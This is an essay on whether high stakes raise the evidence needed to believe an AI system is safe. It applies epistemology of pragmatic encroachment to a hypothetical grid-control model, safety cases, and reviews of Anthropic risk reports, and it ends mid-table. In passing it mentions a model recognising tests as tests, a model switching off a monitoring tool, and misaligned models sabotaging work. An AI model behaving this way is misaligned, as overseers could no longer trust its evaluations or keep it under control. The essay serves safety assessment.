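# High stakes and the evidence needed to believe an AI system is safe

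## The question: when may someone believe an AI system is safe?

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, have disagreed for about two decades over whether the consequences of being wrong affect how much evidence a person needs before believing something. The disagreement matters for any high-stakes belief, including the belief that a particular artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe.

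Suppose an electricity company wants an AI model to draft its emails. A testing firm spends two months giving the model thousands of tasks and hires people to provoke it into misbehaving. The model takes no unauthorised harmful action during the tests. A manager reads the results, concludes that the model is safe, and lets staff use it. They read every draft before sending it. A year later, the company considers having the same model run the regional grid, where it would open and close power lines and start generators without anyone approving its commands. Another manager reads the same results and also concludes that the model is safe. Do the results justify both conclusions equally well?

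Part of the answer is uncontroversial. The second manager is drawing a bolder conclusion from the same results, because tests on office work may reveal little about how a model will run a grid, and a model that controls generators can do damage that an email assistant cannot. To isolate what philosophers disagree about, suppose instead that the testers covered grid control as thoroughly as correspondence, and that both managers are considering the same narrower proposition: over the coming year, this model will do nothing harmful that its operators have not authorised. The results now make that proposition equally probable for both managers, but the consequences of a mistake still differ. If the first manager is wrong, a colleague will probably catch a strange email before it goes out, whereas if the second is wrong, hospitals across a region could lose power.

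Philosophers use "stakes" to mean what someone stands to gain or lose depending on whether the proposition she acts on is true. They have written pairs of cases, about train passengers and sandwiches, in which the stakes differ but the evidence is the same. They ask whether the difference in stakes alone can change what a person may justifiably believe.

### Safety, catastrophe and alignment

When people ask whether a model is safe, they want to know more than whether it stays within its authority. This report uses "safety claim" for the broader claim that a specified AI system, in a specified use and over a specified period, would not cause a catastrophe. Because each safety claim covers a specific use, the electricity company has two to assess for the same model, one for email and one for the grid. It could reasonably accept the first and doubt the second.

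Writers on AI risk set different thresholds for a catastrophe. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Clymer and colleagues, whose framework has shaped much of the later work, have in mind billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A long winter blackout could cause that much harm. Feakins and colleagues doubt that this threshold is clear-cut. They ask whether a badly specified goal, a common fault in AI systems, becomes a hazardous event only once it threatens billions of dollars in damage, and who decides.

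Alignment is narrower than safety. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, uses "AI safety" for the whole effort to prevent harm over a system's life, including the organisations and rules around it. "Alignment" names one part of that effort, the technical problem of keeping the objectives and behaviour of highly capable systems acceptably compatible with human values, even when someone attacks the system or conditions differ from those of its training. A model might therefore be aligned and still contribute to a catastrophe, for example if an intruder stole an operator's password. Misalignment might also do little damage if the model could only draft emails for people to read.

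### What a safety case is

The usual way to defend a safety claim in writing is a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, and Feakins and colleagues list carmaking, healthcare and high-rise buildings among the fields that have since adopted it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two leading AI developers, include safety cases in their safety policies.

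A safety case starts with a single claim, which for the grid might be that the model will not cause a catastrophe while running it. The company then lists the separate ways things could go wrong, for instance that the model issues harmful commands unprompted or that an intruder takes control of it. For each of these, it sets out its precautions and the evidence that they work. The hypothetical file of test results is therefore only material for a safety case. Feakins and colleagues would add that such material comes too late. Safety engineers start the document when they start the design and keep revising it until the system is retired, because an aircraft engine's safety depends on a long series of engineering decisions, and passing its tests is only one part of that.

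Some safety cases deal specifically with alignment. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines an alignment safety case as an argument that a system will not, of its own accord, pursue courses of action that could lead to egregious harm, despite being able to do so. That last condition makes the case much harder to make, because the developer can no longer argue that the model is too weak to do serious harm and must instead argue about how it will behave.

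### Evidence, justification and knowledge

Evidence for a proposition is whatever bears on how likely it is to be true. Kim (2017) makes this precise in *Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology*, a survey of the debate, by calling a fact q truth-relevant to a proposition p if learning q changes the probability of p, that is, if P(p | q) ≠ P(p). Clouds, for example, are truth-relevant to rain. A record of the model switching off a monitoring tool would be truth-relevant to whether it will keep within its authority, but the number of hospitals on the grid, in this example, would not be. Kim initially defines practical factors as those that are not truth-relevant, and the stakes are the main example.

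A belief is epistemically justified when the believer has good enough grounds for thinking it true. Lloyd (2026), in *Pragmatic Encroachment*, an introduction for beginners, notes that many philosophers understand those grounds as evidence. Justification does not guarantee truth. If the model passes well-designed tests flawlessly and later fails, the manager who trusted it may have been justified but mistaken. To know that the model will keep within its authority, the manager needs a justified belief that is also true, and many philosophers think even that is not quite enough.

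A safety claim can be true even if the evidence offered for it is inadequate. In May 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that assesses AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable one, automating research and development. The original version of the review concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim, but the risk could still be as low as Anthropic thinks. Two months earlier, in a review of a different Anthropic report, METR (2026) had agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the same model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", while finding fault with several steps in Anthropic's argument. Its main worry was that the model may have recognised some tests as tests, which would make its good behaviour in them less informative.

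### Who has to make up their minds

Developers face this question first, because they decide whether to release a model and how far to rely on it in their own work. Outside assessors face it next. METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The question then reaches people who have to act on someone else's findings. Navaie mentions those who authorise deployment, allocate funding or set policy, and Feakins and colleagues hold that regulators, users and developers all have a part in deciding how much of the remaining risk to tolerate.

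Members of the public have the least information. They rarely see the full evidence, so they mostly have to judge whether other people have judged well, and sometimes they have no second opinion to consult. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review of the company's newer risk report, published in August 2026, but had not done so.

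### Why a yes-or-no belief matters

Anthropic and METR both discuss how low a risk is. A manager could likewise state a credence instead of a yes-or-no belief. A credence is how probable she takes a proposition to be, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Jackson, in *The relationship between belief and credence* (2020), gives the example of a credence of about 0.9 that tomorrow will be sunny. Outright belief is coarser, because a person either believes a proposition, disbelieves it or withholds belief. Someone who believes it treats it as settled and reasons from it.

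People seem to need outright beliefs because reasoning with credences alone is too much work. Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, describe a man who has twenty minutes to return a rented DVD. An express train costs $3 and will get him to the shop on time. Another train costs $2 but has an even chance of skipping his stop, which would leave him with a $5 late fee. The cheaper train will cost him $4.50 on average, so he takes the express. His calculation ignores the possibility that the scanner rejects his ticket and he has to buy a second one. If he includes it, at a chance of 1 in 10,000, he has to weigh eight outcomes instead of four, and the averages become $3.0003 and $4.5002. The express is still the better choice, and he doesn't have time to include the countless other remote possibilities. Ross and Schroeder conclude that people must have a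 default habit of treating some uncertain propositions as true, and that believing a proposition involves having such a habit towards it.

An engineer who takes the model's good behaviour for granted when planning work on the grid saves effort in the same way. But her plans ignore the possibility that the model causes a blackout.

Outright belief also tends to end the search for more evidence. In *Inquiry and Belief*, Friedman (2019) gives the example of someone tossing four fair coins out of your sight. Your credence that they did not all land heads should be 15/16, or about 0.94, but it still makes sense to wonder and to go and look. The same is true with more coins, even as the credence climbs towards 1. But if you believe outright that they did not all land heads, you treat the question as settled, and Friedman argues that it is incoherent to believe an answer while still trying to find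 it out. A fully rational person can still double-check, but drops the belief first. Brian Weatherson, in a book chapter called *Inquiry*, agrees that to believe something is to treat it as settled, but denies that inquiring into a settled question is always a mistake. He does accept that people typically do not inquire into what they have settled, and that tendency is what matters for safety. A manager with a credence of 0.99 that the model will behave well still has a reason to read the logs, while one who regards the matter as closed may well stop reading them.

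Beliefs also spread through organisations. When the second manager tells her board that the model is safe, the directors may repeat this without the test results or any number, and people further down the line will give the model work because of it. Anthropic's study of its programming agent, Claude Code, offers some evidence of how delegation grows in practice. New users let the agent run without approving its individual steps in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports, and users grant it more autonomy as they gain experience. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. They seem to have replaced one kind of checking with another, and their behaviour doesn't show whether they believe the agent is safe or only safe enough for the task.

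### Purism and pragmatic encroachment

Philosophers give two main answers to the question about the managers. Purism, which Kim calls the orthodox position, holds that only truth-relevant factors determine what a person knows or justifiably believes. If purists are right, the two managers are equally justified because they have the same evidence for the same proposition, no matter how much harm would result if one of them were wrong.

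Pragmatic encroachment is the view that two people with the same evidence can differ in what they know or justifiably believe because their stakes differ. If this view is right, the test results might justify the first manager's belief but not the second's.

Neither Kim nor Lloyd writes about AI, so applying their definitions to the managers extends their work. The two camps can agree on what the second manager should do about the grid. As Lloyd explains purism, high stakes change how a person should act but not what she knows, so a purist can tell the manager to order more tests and keep an engineer at the controls. Defenders of encroachment give the same advice and add that she is not yet justified in believing what she told her board. Navaie proposes that the evidence for a safety claim should be more stringent the more severe and irreversible the possible failures are. Either side could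 accept this principle, though a purist would read it as a rule about when to publish or rely on a claim, and a defender of encroachment could read it as a rule about when to believe one.

Practical matters might bear on belief in another way, which Kim's survey treats separately. Suppose the second manager will earn a bonus if the grid project goes ahead, and that she will argue for it more persuasively if she sincerely believes the model is safe. According to reasons pragmatism, the benefits and harms of holding a belief are reasons for or against holding it, so the bonus would count in favour of believing. In pragmatic encroachment, by contrast, the prospect of a blackout may raise the threshold, the lowest credence or strength of evidence at which her belief would be justified. That prospect is not evidence about how the model will behave, and it does not reward her for believing anything.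 Lloyd points out that encroachment does not support wishful thinking. A person can consistently hold that a possible blackout raises the amount of evidence she needs while giving the bonus no weight.

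## Why the stakes bear on what one may believe

### Deciding that the evidence is strong enough

The idea that worse mistakes call for better evidence is older than the debate over pragmatic encroachment. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists have to apply it. Their job includes accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and since no hypothesis is ever completely verified, they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought this decision depends on how morally bad a mistake would be. In his example, a factory inspector should be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

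Statisticians make the same kind of decision when they choose a significance level. Someone who tests at the 5 per cent level accepts a one-in-twenty risk of rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, and no theory dictates 5 per cent rather than 1. Rudner also wondered how probable the Manhattan Project's scientists wanted it to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction when they detonated it, and whether they ever put the question to themselves in that form.

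Rudner argued that a scientist who only reports how probable a hypothesis is, and leaves it to others to accept it, has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is what she says it is. The same goes for an assessor who reports that the risk from an AI model is very low.

This answer still leaves a gap between accepting a hypothesis and believing it. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, in a survey also titled *Pragmatic Encroachment*, note that Rudner seems to treat acceptance as something people can decide to do. The manager who wants a model to run the grid can decide to accept a safety claim on her company's behalf, but she cannot simply decide to believe it. A purist could therefore agree with Rudner about acceptance and still hold that evidence alone determines whether her belief is justified.

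### Two trains to Foxboro

Fantl and McGrath (2002), in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, begin their argument about belief itself with a pair of cases. In the first, you are at a station in Boston, about to take a train to Providence for a relaxed visit with friends. You ask a stranger whether the train makes all the little stops, such as Foxboro. He says it does, and that someone told him so when he bought his ticket. You would slightly prefer an express, but you don't much mind.

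In the second case, your career depends on getting to Foxboro, the sooner the better. You have a ticket for a train that leaves in two hours and would get you there only just in time. Then you overhear a stranger say that a train leaving in fifteen minutes stops in Foxboro. According to Fantl and McGrath, the stranger's word is intuitively enough in the first case, but not in the second, for you to know that the train stops there. Your evidence is the same in both cases, so if these intuitions are correct, purism is false.

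Fantl and McGrath do trust the intuitions, but they don't think the intuitions force a purist to abandon purism. The philosopher Richard Foley distinguishes responsible belief, which requires more evidence when the issue matters more, from epistemically rational belief, which does not. On his view, the worried passenger might be irresponsible to take the stranger's word, yet no less rational in doing so than the relaxed passenger. Keith Lehrer suggests that when a lot depends on whether p is true, it may be inappropriate to say "I know that p" even if one does know it.

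It is also unclear how many people share the intuitions. Roeber's *How to Argue for Pragmatic Encroachment* cites experiments on a similar pair of bank cases. They suggest that the supposed reaction to the high-stakes case may not be intuitive at all. An argument for encroachment would be safer if it started from a principle that purists also find hard to deny.

### From knowing to acting

People often cite what they know to defend what they do. Lloyd gives the example of someone lying in bed and wondering about the oven. If she knows she turned it off, she doesn't need to get up and check, and if she does need to check, she doesn't know. Fantl and McGrath turn this idea into an argument. Let S be any person, p any proposition and A any action open to her:

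1. S knows p.
2. S also knows that A is her best option if p is true.
3. So S knows that A is her best option.
4. So it is rational for S to do A.

"Best" here means best in light of all her goals. Line 3 follows if people can extend their knowledge by simple deduction. Fantl and McGrath support line 4 by pointing out that it would sound incoherent to say, "I know this train stops in Foxboro, and I know that if it does I should just get on, but I'd better not just get on."

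The argument also works in reverse. The worried passenger knows that if the train stops in Foxboro, her best option is to board without asking more questions. But it isn't rational for her to board without asking, so she must not know that the train stops there.

The step from line 3 to line 4 can be disputed. On the standard theory of rational choice, people should pick the option with the highest expected value, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Expected value can differ from actual value. In Roeber's example, a coin has landed heads but nobody has looked at it yet, and a dollar bet on heads has an expected value of zero but an actual value of one dollar. A purist could therefore say that the passenger knows, though not with certainty, that boarding will turn out best, but should check anyway because checking has the higher expected value.

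Roeber's answer builds on Fantl and McGrath's remark that people care more about getting the best results than about getting the best expected results. If so, expected value seems to matter mainly when a person doesn't know which option will turn out best. Roeber applies this idea to a quiz in which a volunteer who knows about birds wins a jellybean for correctly saying whether hawks are raptors. In a second version, a wrong answer also brings an unbearable electric shock. She clearly shouldn't risk the shock for a jellybean. But if she still knew that hawks are raptors, she could deduce that answering "yes" would have the best consequences, so it would be fine to answer. Roeber concludes that she doesn't know it in the second version, while granting that, intuitively, she does. Anyone reluctant to give up that intuition could use the same example to reject the step to line 4.

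### Preferring as if p

The argument so far covers only people who know which action would be best if p were true. Fantl and McGrath think this is too narrow, and they illustrate why with the card game Hearts. You hold the ace and the two of diamonds. You don't know that the ace would be the better card to play if someone led diamonds, because you could get stuck with the queen of spades. Still, the ace is the wiser choice given a diamond lead, so when the player on your right leads the five of diamonds, you should prefer to play it. In general, if S knows that p, and it is rational for her to prefer A to B given p, then it is rational for her to prefer A to B in fact. A and B can now be any two states of affairs, and to prefer A to B given p is to prefer A-and-p to B-and-p.

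They then extend the argument from knowledge to justification. They call a person's belief "justified" when her evidence is good enough for her to know it, so that if she doesn't know it, the reason is something other than her evidence. Suppose two passengers on different trains have the same evidence and the same goals, and each is justified in believing that her train will stop in Foxboro. The first is right, but the second's train breaks down on the way. What a person may rationally prefer depends on her evidence and her goals, so the same preferences were rational for both passengers when they boarded. Therefore, if knowing p requires certain preferences to be rational, being justified in believing p requires it too. This matters for safety claims because people have to decide whether to rely on a system before they find out whether it is safe.

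Finally, Fantl and McGrath argue that the match between the two sets of preferences has to hold in both directions. If S is justified in believing p and it is rational for her to prefer A to B in fact, it must also be rational for her to prefer A to B given p. Write A ≻ B for "it is rational for S to prefer A to B". Then S is rational to "prefer as if p" when, for any A and B:

A ≻ B if and only if (A and p) ≻ (B and p)

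Their final condition is therefore that S is justified in believing p only if it is rational for S to prefer as if p. This means the remaining chance that p is false must be too small to change what S should prefer. Philosophers also call this condition practical adequacy.

The relaxed passenger meets this condition. She should board without asking further, and the same is true if we assume the train stops in Foxboro. The worried passenger does not meet it. She should ask more questions, because being wrong would be so bad for her, but if we assume the train stops there, asking would only waste her time.

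Rudner did not explain how much more evidence is needed when a mistake would be worse. Under Fantl and McGrath's condition, a person who is justified in believing p must have at least enough evidence for p that the action that would be best if p were true is also the best action given that evidence.

### A necessary condition, not a sufficient one

Someone can meet this condition and still have an unjustified belief. Suppose a traveller bound for Providence guesses that the train stops in Foxboro. She will board whether or not it does, so the chance that she is wrong makes no difference to what she should do. Her belief is still unjustified, because it is only a guess.

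Some practical stakes do not count against a belief. Fantl and McGrath imagine that someone offers you a large reward for checking what day it is, when you already have plenty of evidence that it is Tuesday. You should check, even supposing it is Tuesday, because you get the reward either way. You therefore meet the condition, and you may be justified in believing that it is Tuesday before you look. They make a similar point about a person threatened with pain unless she stops believing that George W. Bush is president (they were writing in 2002). The threat gives her a good reason to get rid of the belief, but it does not make the belief unjustified, because the pain does not depend on whether Bush is president.

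The same reasoning applies to the electricity company. Suppose its insurer won't cover anything unless the company runs another round of tests, however good the earlier results were. The manager should then prefer to run the tests even assuming the model is safe, so her preference would not show that she lacks justification for believing the model is safe.

### When only certainty will do

In a footnote headed "The World is at Stake", Fantl and McGrath take their condition to its limit. Someone has to choose between two actions, A and B. Her choice has no effect on whether p is true, and the outcomes are these:

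| | If p is true | If p is false |
|---|---|---|
| Do A | Small gain | Infinite loss |
| Do B | Smaller gain | 0 |

If p is true, A is slightly better than B. Let c be the probability of p given her evidence. The expected value of A is c × (small gain) − (1 − c) × ∞, which is infinitely bad for any c below 1. The expected value of B is never below zero. So unless c is exactly 1, she should prefer B, even though she should prefer A given p. She is therefore not justified in believing p.

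Fantl and McGrath accept this result even when p is the proposition that she has hands and A is trying to make a fist. They think they would be rational to make the fist themselves, because each believes he has the strongest form of certainty that he has hands. A person whose probability for p fell even slightly below 1 would not be justified in believing that she has hands, at least while she faced that choice. They deny that this makes knowledge too demanding in general, because their condition requires certainty only where a person needs it to choose well, and most choices don't require it.

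If the footnote's table described the choice to deploy an AI model, no amount of testing could justify the belief that the model was safe, because no test makes anything certain. But a winter blackout, however terrible, is a finite loss, so some probability of safety below 1 will be enough, depending on what there is to gain. Treating a worse catastrophe as infinitely bad would not settle which option is better, because in practice the cautious option would probably carry some tiny risk of the same catastrophe, and then both options would have an infinitely bad expected value.

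### Knowledge as a reason to act

Hawthorne and Stanley, in *Knowledge and Action* (2008), do not dispute Fantl and McGrath's principle about knowledge, but they think it is incomplete. They describe a doctor who performs a dangerous operation. The risk is worth taking, but the doctor operates on the grounds that the patient will not die. Operating is better than not operating, both in fact and assuming the patient survives, so the choice satisfies the principle. Yet the doctor should not have taken the patient's survival for granted.

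To explain what went wrong, Hawthorne and Stanley propose that a person should treat p as a reason for acting only if she knows p. They think a doctor who uses a needle without knowing it is safe is, on the face of it, negligent, even if he is very confident and the needle turns out to be fine. They also defend the converse for choices where the best option depends on whether p is true. In such a choice, it is appropriate for a person who knows p to treat it as a reason.

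People can still act under uncertainty, because they can know how likely something is. A walker might take an umbrella because she knows that rain is fairly likely. If she had believed outright that it would rain, she would have cancelled the walk. Similarly, a manager might have a model draft emails because he knows that it is unlikely to make serious mistakes, without treating it as settled that the model is safe.

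Hawthorne and Stanley also find a problem with combining beliefs. Suppose an action would bring you a £10 fine under each of two laws, if those laws are in force. You are 0.9 confident that each is in force but only 0.8 confident that both are. The action might be worth taking given your actual uncertainty, and still worth taking if you assumed that either law was in force, but not if you assumed that both were. On Fantl and McGrath's approach, you could then know of each law that it is in force without knowing that both are. Hawthorne and Stanley count this against the approach, because they want people to be able to combine what they know. The problem could easily arise for a safety case, which deals separately with each way a system might fail. A manager's belief that the model will not issue harmful commands unprompted and her belief that no intruder will take control of it might each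 meet the condition, while her belief in both together does not.

In their 2009 book, *Knowledge in an Uncertain World*, Fantl and McGrath also put their view in terms of reasons. If someone knows a proposition p, then p is "warranted enough" to justify her in any action or belief. Boyd explains in a review of the book that p is warranted enough when no weakness in her epistemic position on p prevents it from justifying her, though other things still might. In a later paper, Fantl and McGrath mention a thief who is well informed about a bank's poor security. The robbery is wrong, but not because the thief needed better evidence about the alarms.

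The book makes the same claim about justified belief, whether or not the belief is true. In another review, Littlejohn points out that this separates Fantl and McGrath from Hawthorne and Stanley, who require knowledge. The difference would affect how we judge a manager whose well-supported belief in a model's safety turned out to be false. She could have been justified in acting on it according to Fantl and McGrath, whereas Hawthorne and Stanley would say she acted on something she did not know, though she might have a good excuse.

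### Where fallibilism comes in

A purist can accept that knowledge must be practically adequate. To reach the conclusion that knowledge depends on the stakes, the argument needs another premise, which Fantl and McGrath (2019), in *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment*, set out as follows:

1. Knowing p requires an epistemic position on p that is strong enough to be practically adequate.
2. Whether a given strength of position is practically adequate can vary with the stakes, even if that strength is compatible with knowing p.
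3. So whether someone knows p can vary with the stakes.

The strength of someone's epistemic position depends on truth-relevant matters such as her evidence. The second premise relies on fallibilism, the view that a person can know something without being certain of it. An infallibilist, who thinks knowledge requires a probability of 1, can reject that premise. If p is certain, there is no chance of error, so the size of the possible loss doesn't matter. The infallibilist can therefore remain a purist while agreeing that knowledge must be practically adequate.

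Infallibilism implies that people know very little. Fantl and McGrath (2012), in *It's Not Just About Knowledge*, explain that if you are certain of something, it is rational to bet on it at any odds and for any stakes. They were writing on a Tuesday and thought they knew it was Tuesday, but they would not have accepted a bet that paid one euro if they were right and ended the world if they were wrong. An infallibilist has to say that they did not know what day it was. Likewise, neither train passenger would know that the train stops in Foxboro, and neither manager could know that the model is safe, even for drafting emails. Fantl and McGrath say they would happily give up the claim that knowledge depends on the stakes if infallibilism were defensible.

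In their 2002 paper, they argue that a purist can keep the condition on justified belief only by requiring, for any justified belief, evidence so good that anyone who had it would be rational to prefer as if p, no matter what was at stake. Suppose that weaker evidence were enough to justify the belief for a person with little at stake. Someone else has the same evidence but faces a choice in which it is not rational for her to prefer as if p. According to purism, she is justified too, since her evidence is the same, but that violates the condition.

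The stricter standard is hard to accept. Sitting at home, you seem justified in believing that your car is in the driveway because you remember parking it there. If lives depended on whether it was there, and you had time to look, you should look. Under the stricter standard, the fact that you should look in that case would be enough to mean you were never justified. A purist who finds this as unacceptable as infallibilism has to reject the condition, and Roeber lists several philosophers who have offered counterexamples to principles of this kind.

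Hawthorne and Stanley's position is harder to classify because they hold that whatever a person knows has a probability of 1 for her. But they measure probability relative to everything she knows, so a claim gets this probability once she knows it, and she does not need to reach a probability of 1 before she can know it. On Stanley's view, according to Fantl and McGrath's survey, a person who loses knowledge because the stakes rise also loses the probability of 1. Fantl and McGrath find this hard to believe. Being offered an enormous bet that a die will land on six, for example, does not make a six any less likely.

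### The argument applied to a safety claim

In *Practical Matters Affect Whether You Know*, Fantl and McGrath (2014) apply their view to a belief about a ship's safety, starting with a story by the Victorian philosopher William Clifford. A shipowner has doubts about an old, often-repaired ship that is due to carry emigrants. He talks himself out of them, sends the ship to sea without an overhaul, and collects the insurance money when it sinks. Clifford condemned the belief as well as the action, and thought the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had come home.

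Fantl and McGrath add a visitor to a nautical museum who reads on a placard that an old three-masted ship is still seaworthy, thinks "How about that!", and moves on. They hold that she can know this from the placard. But if the shipowner had only a placard to go on, he would not know that his ship was seaworthy, because a placard is not enough evidence to risk hundreds of lives on.

They do not discuss AI, but their argument carries over to the grid. Let p be the safety claim that this model would not cause a catastrophe if it ran the grid unsupervised for the coming year. A student who has no decision to make about the model reads the company's test results online and comes to believe p. Assume that the results are good enough for her to know p if it is true. The second manager has read the same results, but she must decide whether to connect the model now or spend another two months testing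 it. Because p concerns what the model would do if it ran the grid, her choice does not affect whether p is true.

If p is true, she should connect the model now, since further tests would find nothing seriously wrong and would delay her by two months. But the results leave some chance that p is false, and even a small chance of a blackout that kills thousands could easily outweigh the harm of a two-month delay. If it does, she should prefer to keep testing, which is not what she should prefer given p. She is then not justified in believing p under Fantl and McGrath's condition, although the student may be.

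A purist who rejects the condition would say that the manager is as justified as the student and should run the tests anyway. Fantl and McGrath use an imaginary conversation to try to show how odd this combination is. A shipowner tells his son that the ship is seaworthy. The son agrees, and adds that it will therefore return safely from a modest voyage. Yet when his father says that an inspection would be a waste of money, the son asks what reason he has to think so. The father can reply that inspecting a seaworthy ship would only reveal that it is seaworthy. If the electricity company's directors agree with the manager that the model is safe, they will find it just as hard to explain why she should pay for more tests.

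Higher stakes do not always make a belief harder to justify. Fantl and McGrath (2019) claim only that a difference in stakes affects knowledge in some pairs of cases. Suppose the grid's existing control system is failing and will probably black out the region within weeks. Connecting the model now might then be the better choice both in fact and given p, even though more lives depend on the decision than before. If so, this choice would no longer make the manager fail the condition.

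It would be strange, though, if the manager became justified in believing the model is safe because the old system was breaking down. Fantl and McGrath discuss a similar case in which a man would miss his son's birthday party if he queued at the bank on Friday. They deny that the party entitles him to assume the bank will be open on Saturday. Hawthorne and Stanley's doctor makes the same kind of mistake by acting on the assumption that the patient will live. The manager may be right to connect the model, but her reason should be something she knows, perhaps that the model is less likely to fail than the system it replaces.

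## Stating the claim, the decision and whose losses count

The manager who wants to connect the model to the grid might have good evidence that it is less likely to fail than the old control system, but poor evidence that it is safe. She has to decide exactly what she is claiming before anyone can say how much evidence she needs.

### Three ways to word the claim

Suppose she claims, "This model is safe for running this grid this year." She has named a system, a use and a period, and a single catastrophe would prove her wrong. Her evidence has to concern this version of the model doing this job. Results from an earlier version count only as far as she has reason to think the new one behaves the same way.

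"The risk is below 1%" sounds more modest, but it is incomplete without a specified outcome and time period. A 1% risk every year comes to about 9.6% over ten years, if the years are independent. What happens in a given year also does little to confirm or refute the claim. A catastrophe could happen even if the true risk that year is 0.5%, and probably won't happen even if it is 20%.

The claim "alignment has succeeded" doesn't specify a use or a period. To support it, a developer would have to show that the model's objectives are acceptable in any job someone might give it. Even then, the model could contribute to a catastrophe. The claim is also ambiguous, because it could refer to one model or to the technical problem as a whole.

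Developers can word such claims carefully. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" chance that a misaligned model would act on its own in ways that helped bring about a catastrophe. This conclusion covers only the models Anthropic had deployed as of summer 2025, and it does not cover people who misuse a model on purpose.

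Careless readers can still merge claims that an author kept separate. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned about extinction. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that Hubinger also described the risk from existing models as "low" and said the worry was about future systems that might improve themselves.

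These statements are consistent because they concern different systems and different periods. Someone who merged them might wrongly conclude that Hubinger gives today's models a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, or that he thinks AI in general is low-risk. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. So he can accept that a current model is low-risk while denying that the general problem of alignment has been solved.

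### A probability in the claim and confidence in the claim

Percentages also cause confusion because safety cases use probability in two ways, which *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls internal and external. In the internal approach, the probability is part of the main claim. In parts of the nuclear industry, for example, the claim may concern how likely a system is to fail when it is needed. In the external approach, the main claim is flat, such as "the system is correct", and the assessors estimate how confident they are that it is true.

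They suggest that a safety case could use both a probability inside the claim and the assessors' confidence in the claim. The probability could cover chance events in the world, such as how many sensors fail during a mission, while the confidence covers doubts about whether the evidence is conclusive.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the grid model's risk of causing a catastrophe this year is below 1%. Her credence in a catastrophe may still need to be above 1%. If she thinks the risk would be 30% if she is wrong and at most 1% if she is right, her credence could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30%, or 3.9%, with 3 percentage points of that coming from the possibility that her claim is false.

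The wording of the claim also affects what the manager can decide once she believes it. If she knew that the model would not cause a catastrophe, she would have no reason to pay for two more months of tests. If she knew only that the risk was below 1%, she might still have a good reason, because a 0.9% chance of a deadly blackout could easily justify a delay. The claim about risk is easier to support, but she still has to weigh the remaining risk against the delay.

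### What the model would do if deployed

The safety claim cannot simply be that the model will cause no catastrophe this year, because the manager's decision affects whether that is true. Fantl and McGrath exclude such cases from their condition on justified belief, and they use another train example to explain why.

You need to get to Foxboro, but the conductor is your sworn enemy. If you board, he will skip Foxboro, and if you stay on the platform, he will stop there. You know all this, so you decide not to board. But now you seem able to argue as follows:

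1. The train will stop in Foxboro.
2. If the train will stop in Foxboro, taking it is the best thing you can do.
3. So taking the train is the best thing you can do.

The premises look true, but the conclusion is clearly false because the train would no longer stop in Foxboro if you were on it. Fantl and McGrath therefore restrict their condition to choices in which the person has no reason to believe that her action will affect whether p is true.

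They were not thinking about AI, but the electricity company could make the same mistake. Suppose the directors have firmly decided not to connect the model. They can then be sure that it will not black out the region this year. They could reason that, since it won't cause a blackout, connecting it would save money with no downside, and conclude that they should connect it after all. But their only reason for expecting no blackout was that they weren't going to connect it.

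Fantl and McGrath find a similar fault in an argument they paraphrase from Shakespeare's *Henry V*. The king's soldiers are badly outnumbered. If they win, being outnumbered will bring them more glory, and if they lose, it will spare them shame, so it is better to be outnumbered either way. This reasoning fails because being outnumbered makes them more likely to lose. A developer would make the same mistake if it argued that, whether or not a catastrophe happens, it would be better off having released its model.

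A safety claim avoids the trap because it is about what the model would do if it ran the grid. Connecting the model to the grid does not change whether the claim is true, just as dropping a glass does not change whether it was fragile beforehand. But the claim must specify the version of the model and the precautions around it. If engineers retrain the model after tests reveal a fault, or the company decides to have an engineer approve every command, the company needs a new claim.

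Hubinger's 10% is harder to reword this way. Whether AI kills everyone within a decade depends partly on what developers choose to build, so they should not treat his estimate as fixed when making that choice.

### Stanley's five bank cases

Once the claim is clear, we still need to ask whose losses raise the standard of evidence for believing it. Stanley's *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) gives five versions of a story about a bank. Hannah and her wife Sarah are driving home on a Friday with paychecks to deposit, and the queues at the bank are long. Hannah was there on a Saturday two weeks ago and found it open, so they could come back tomorrow. In the story, the bank will in fact be open.

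In Low Stakes, it doesn't matter when Hannah and Sarah deposit the money, and Hannah says she knows the bank will be open. In High Stakes, they have a payment due and very little in their account. Sarah points out that banks change their hours, and Hannah admits she doesn't know. In Ignorant High Stakes, the payment is due but neither is aware of it, and Hannah says she knows the bank will be open.

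In the other two versions, the speaker and the person she speaks about have different stakes. In one, Jill, who has nothing at stake and has never heard about the payment, tells a friend that Hannah knows the bank will be open. In the last, Hannah phones Bill, who also has nothing at stake. He says the bank was open when he went on a Saturday two weeks ago, and Hannah tells Sarah that he doesn't really know it will be open tomorrow.

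| Case | Stakes for the person with the belief | Stakes for the person judging it | Intuitively, does the person know? |
|---|---|---|---|
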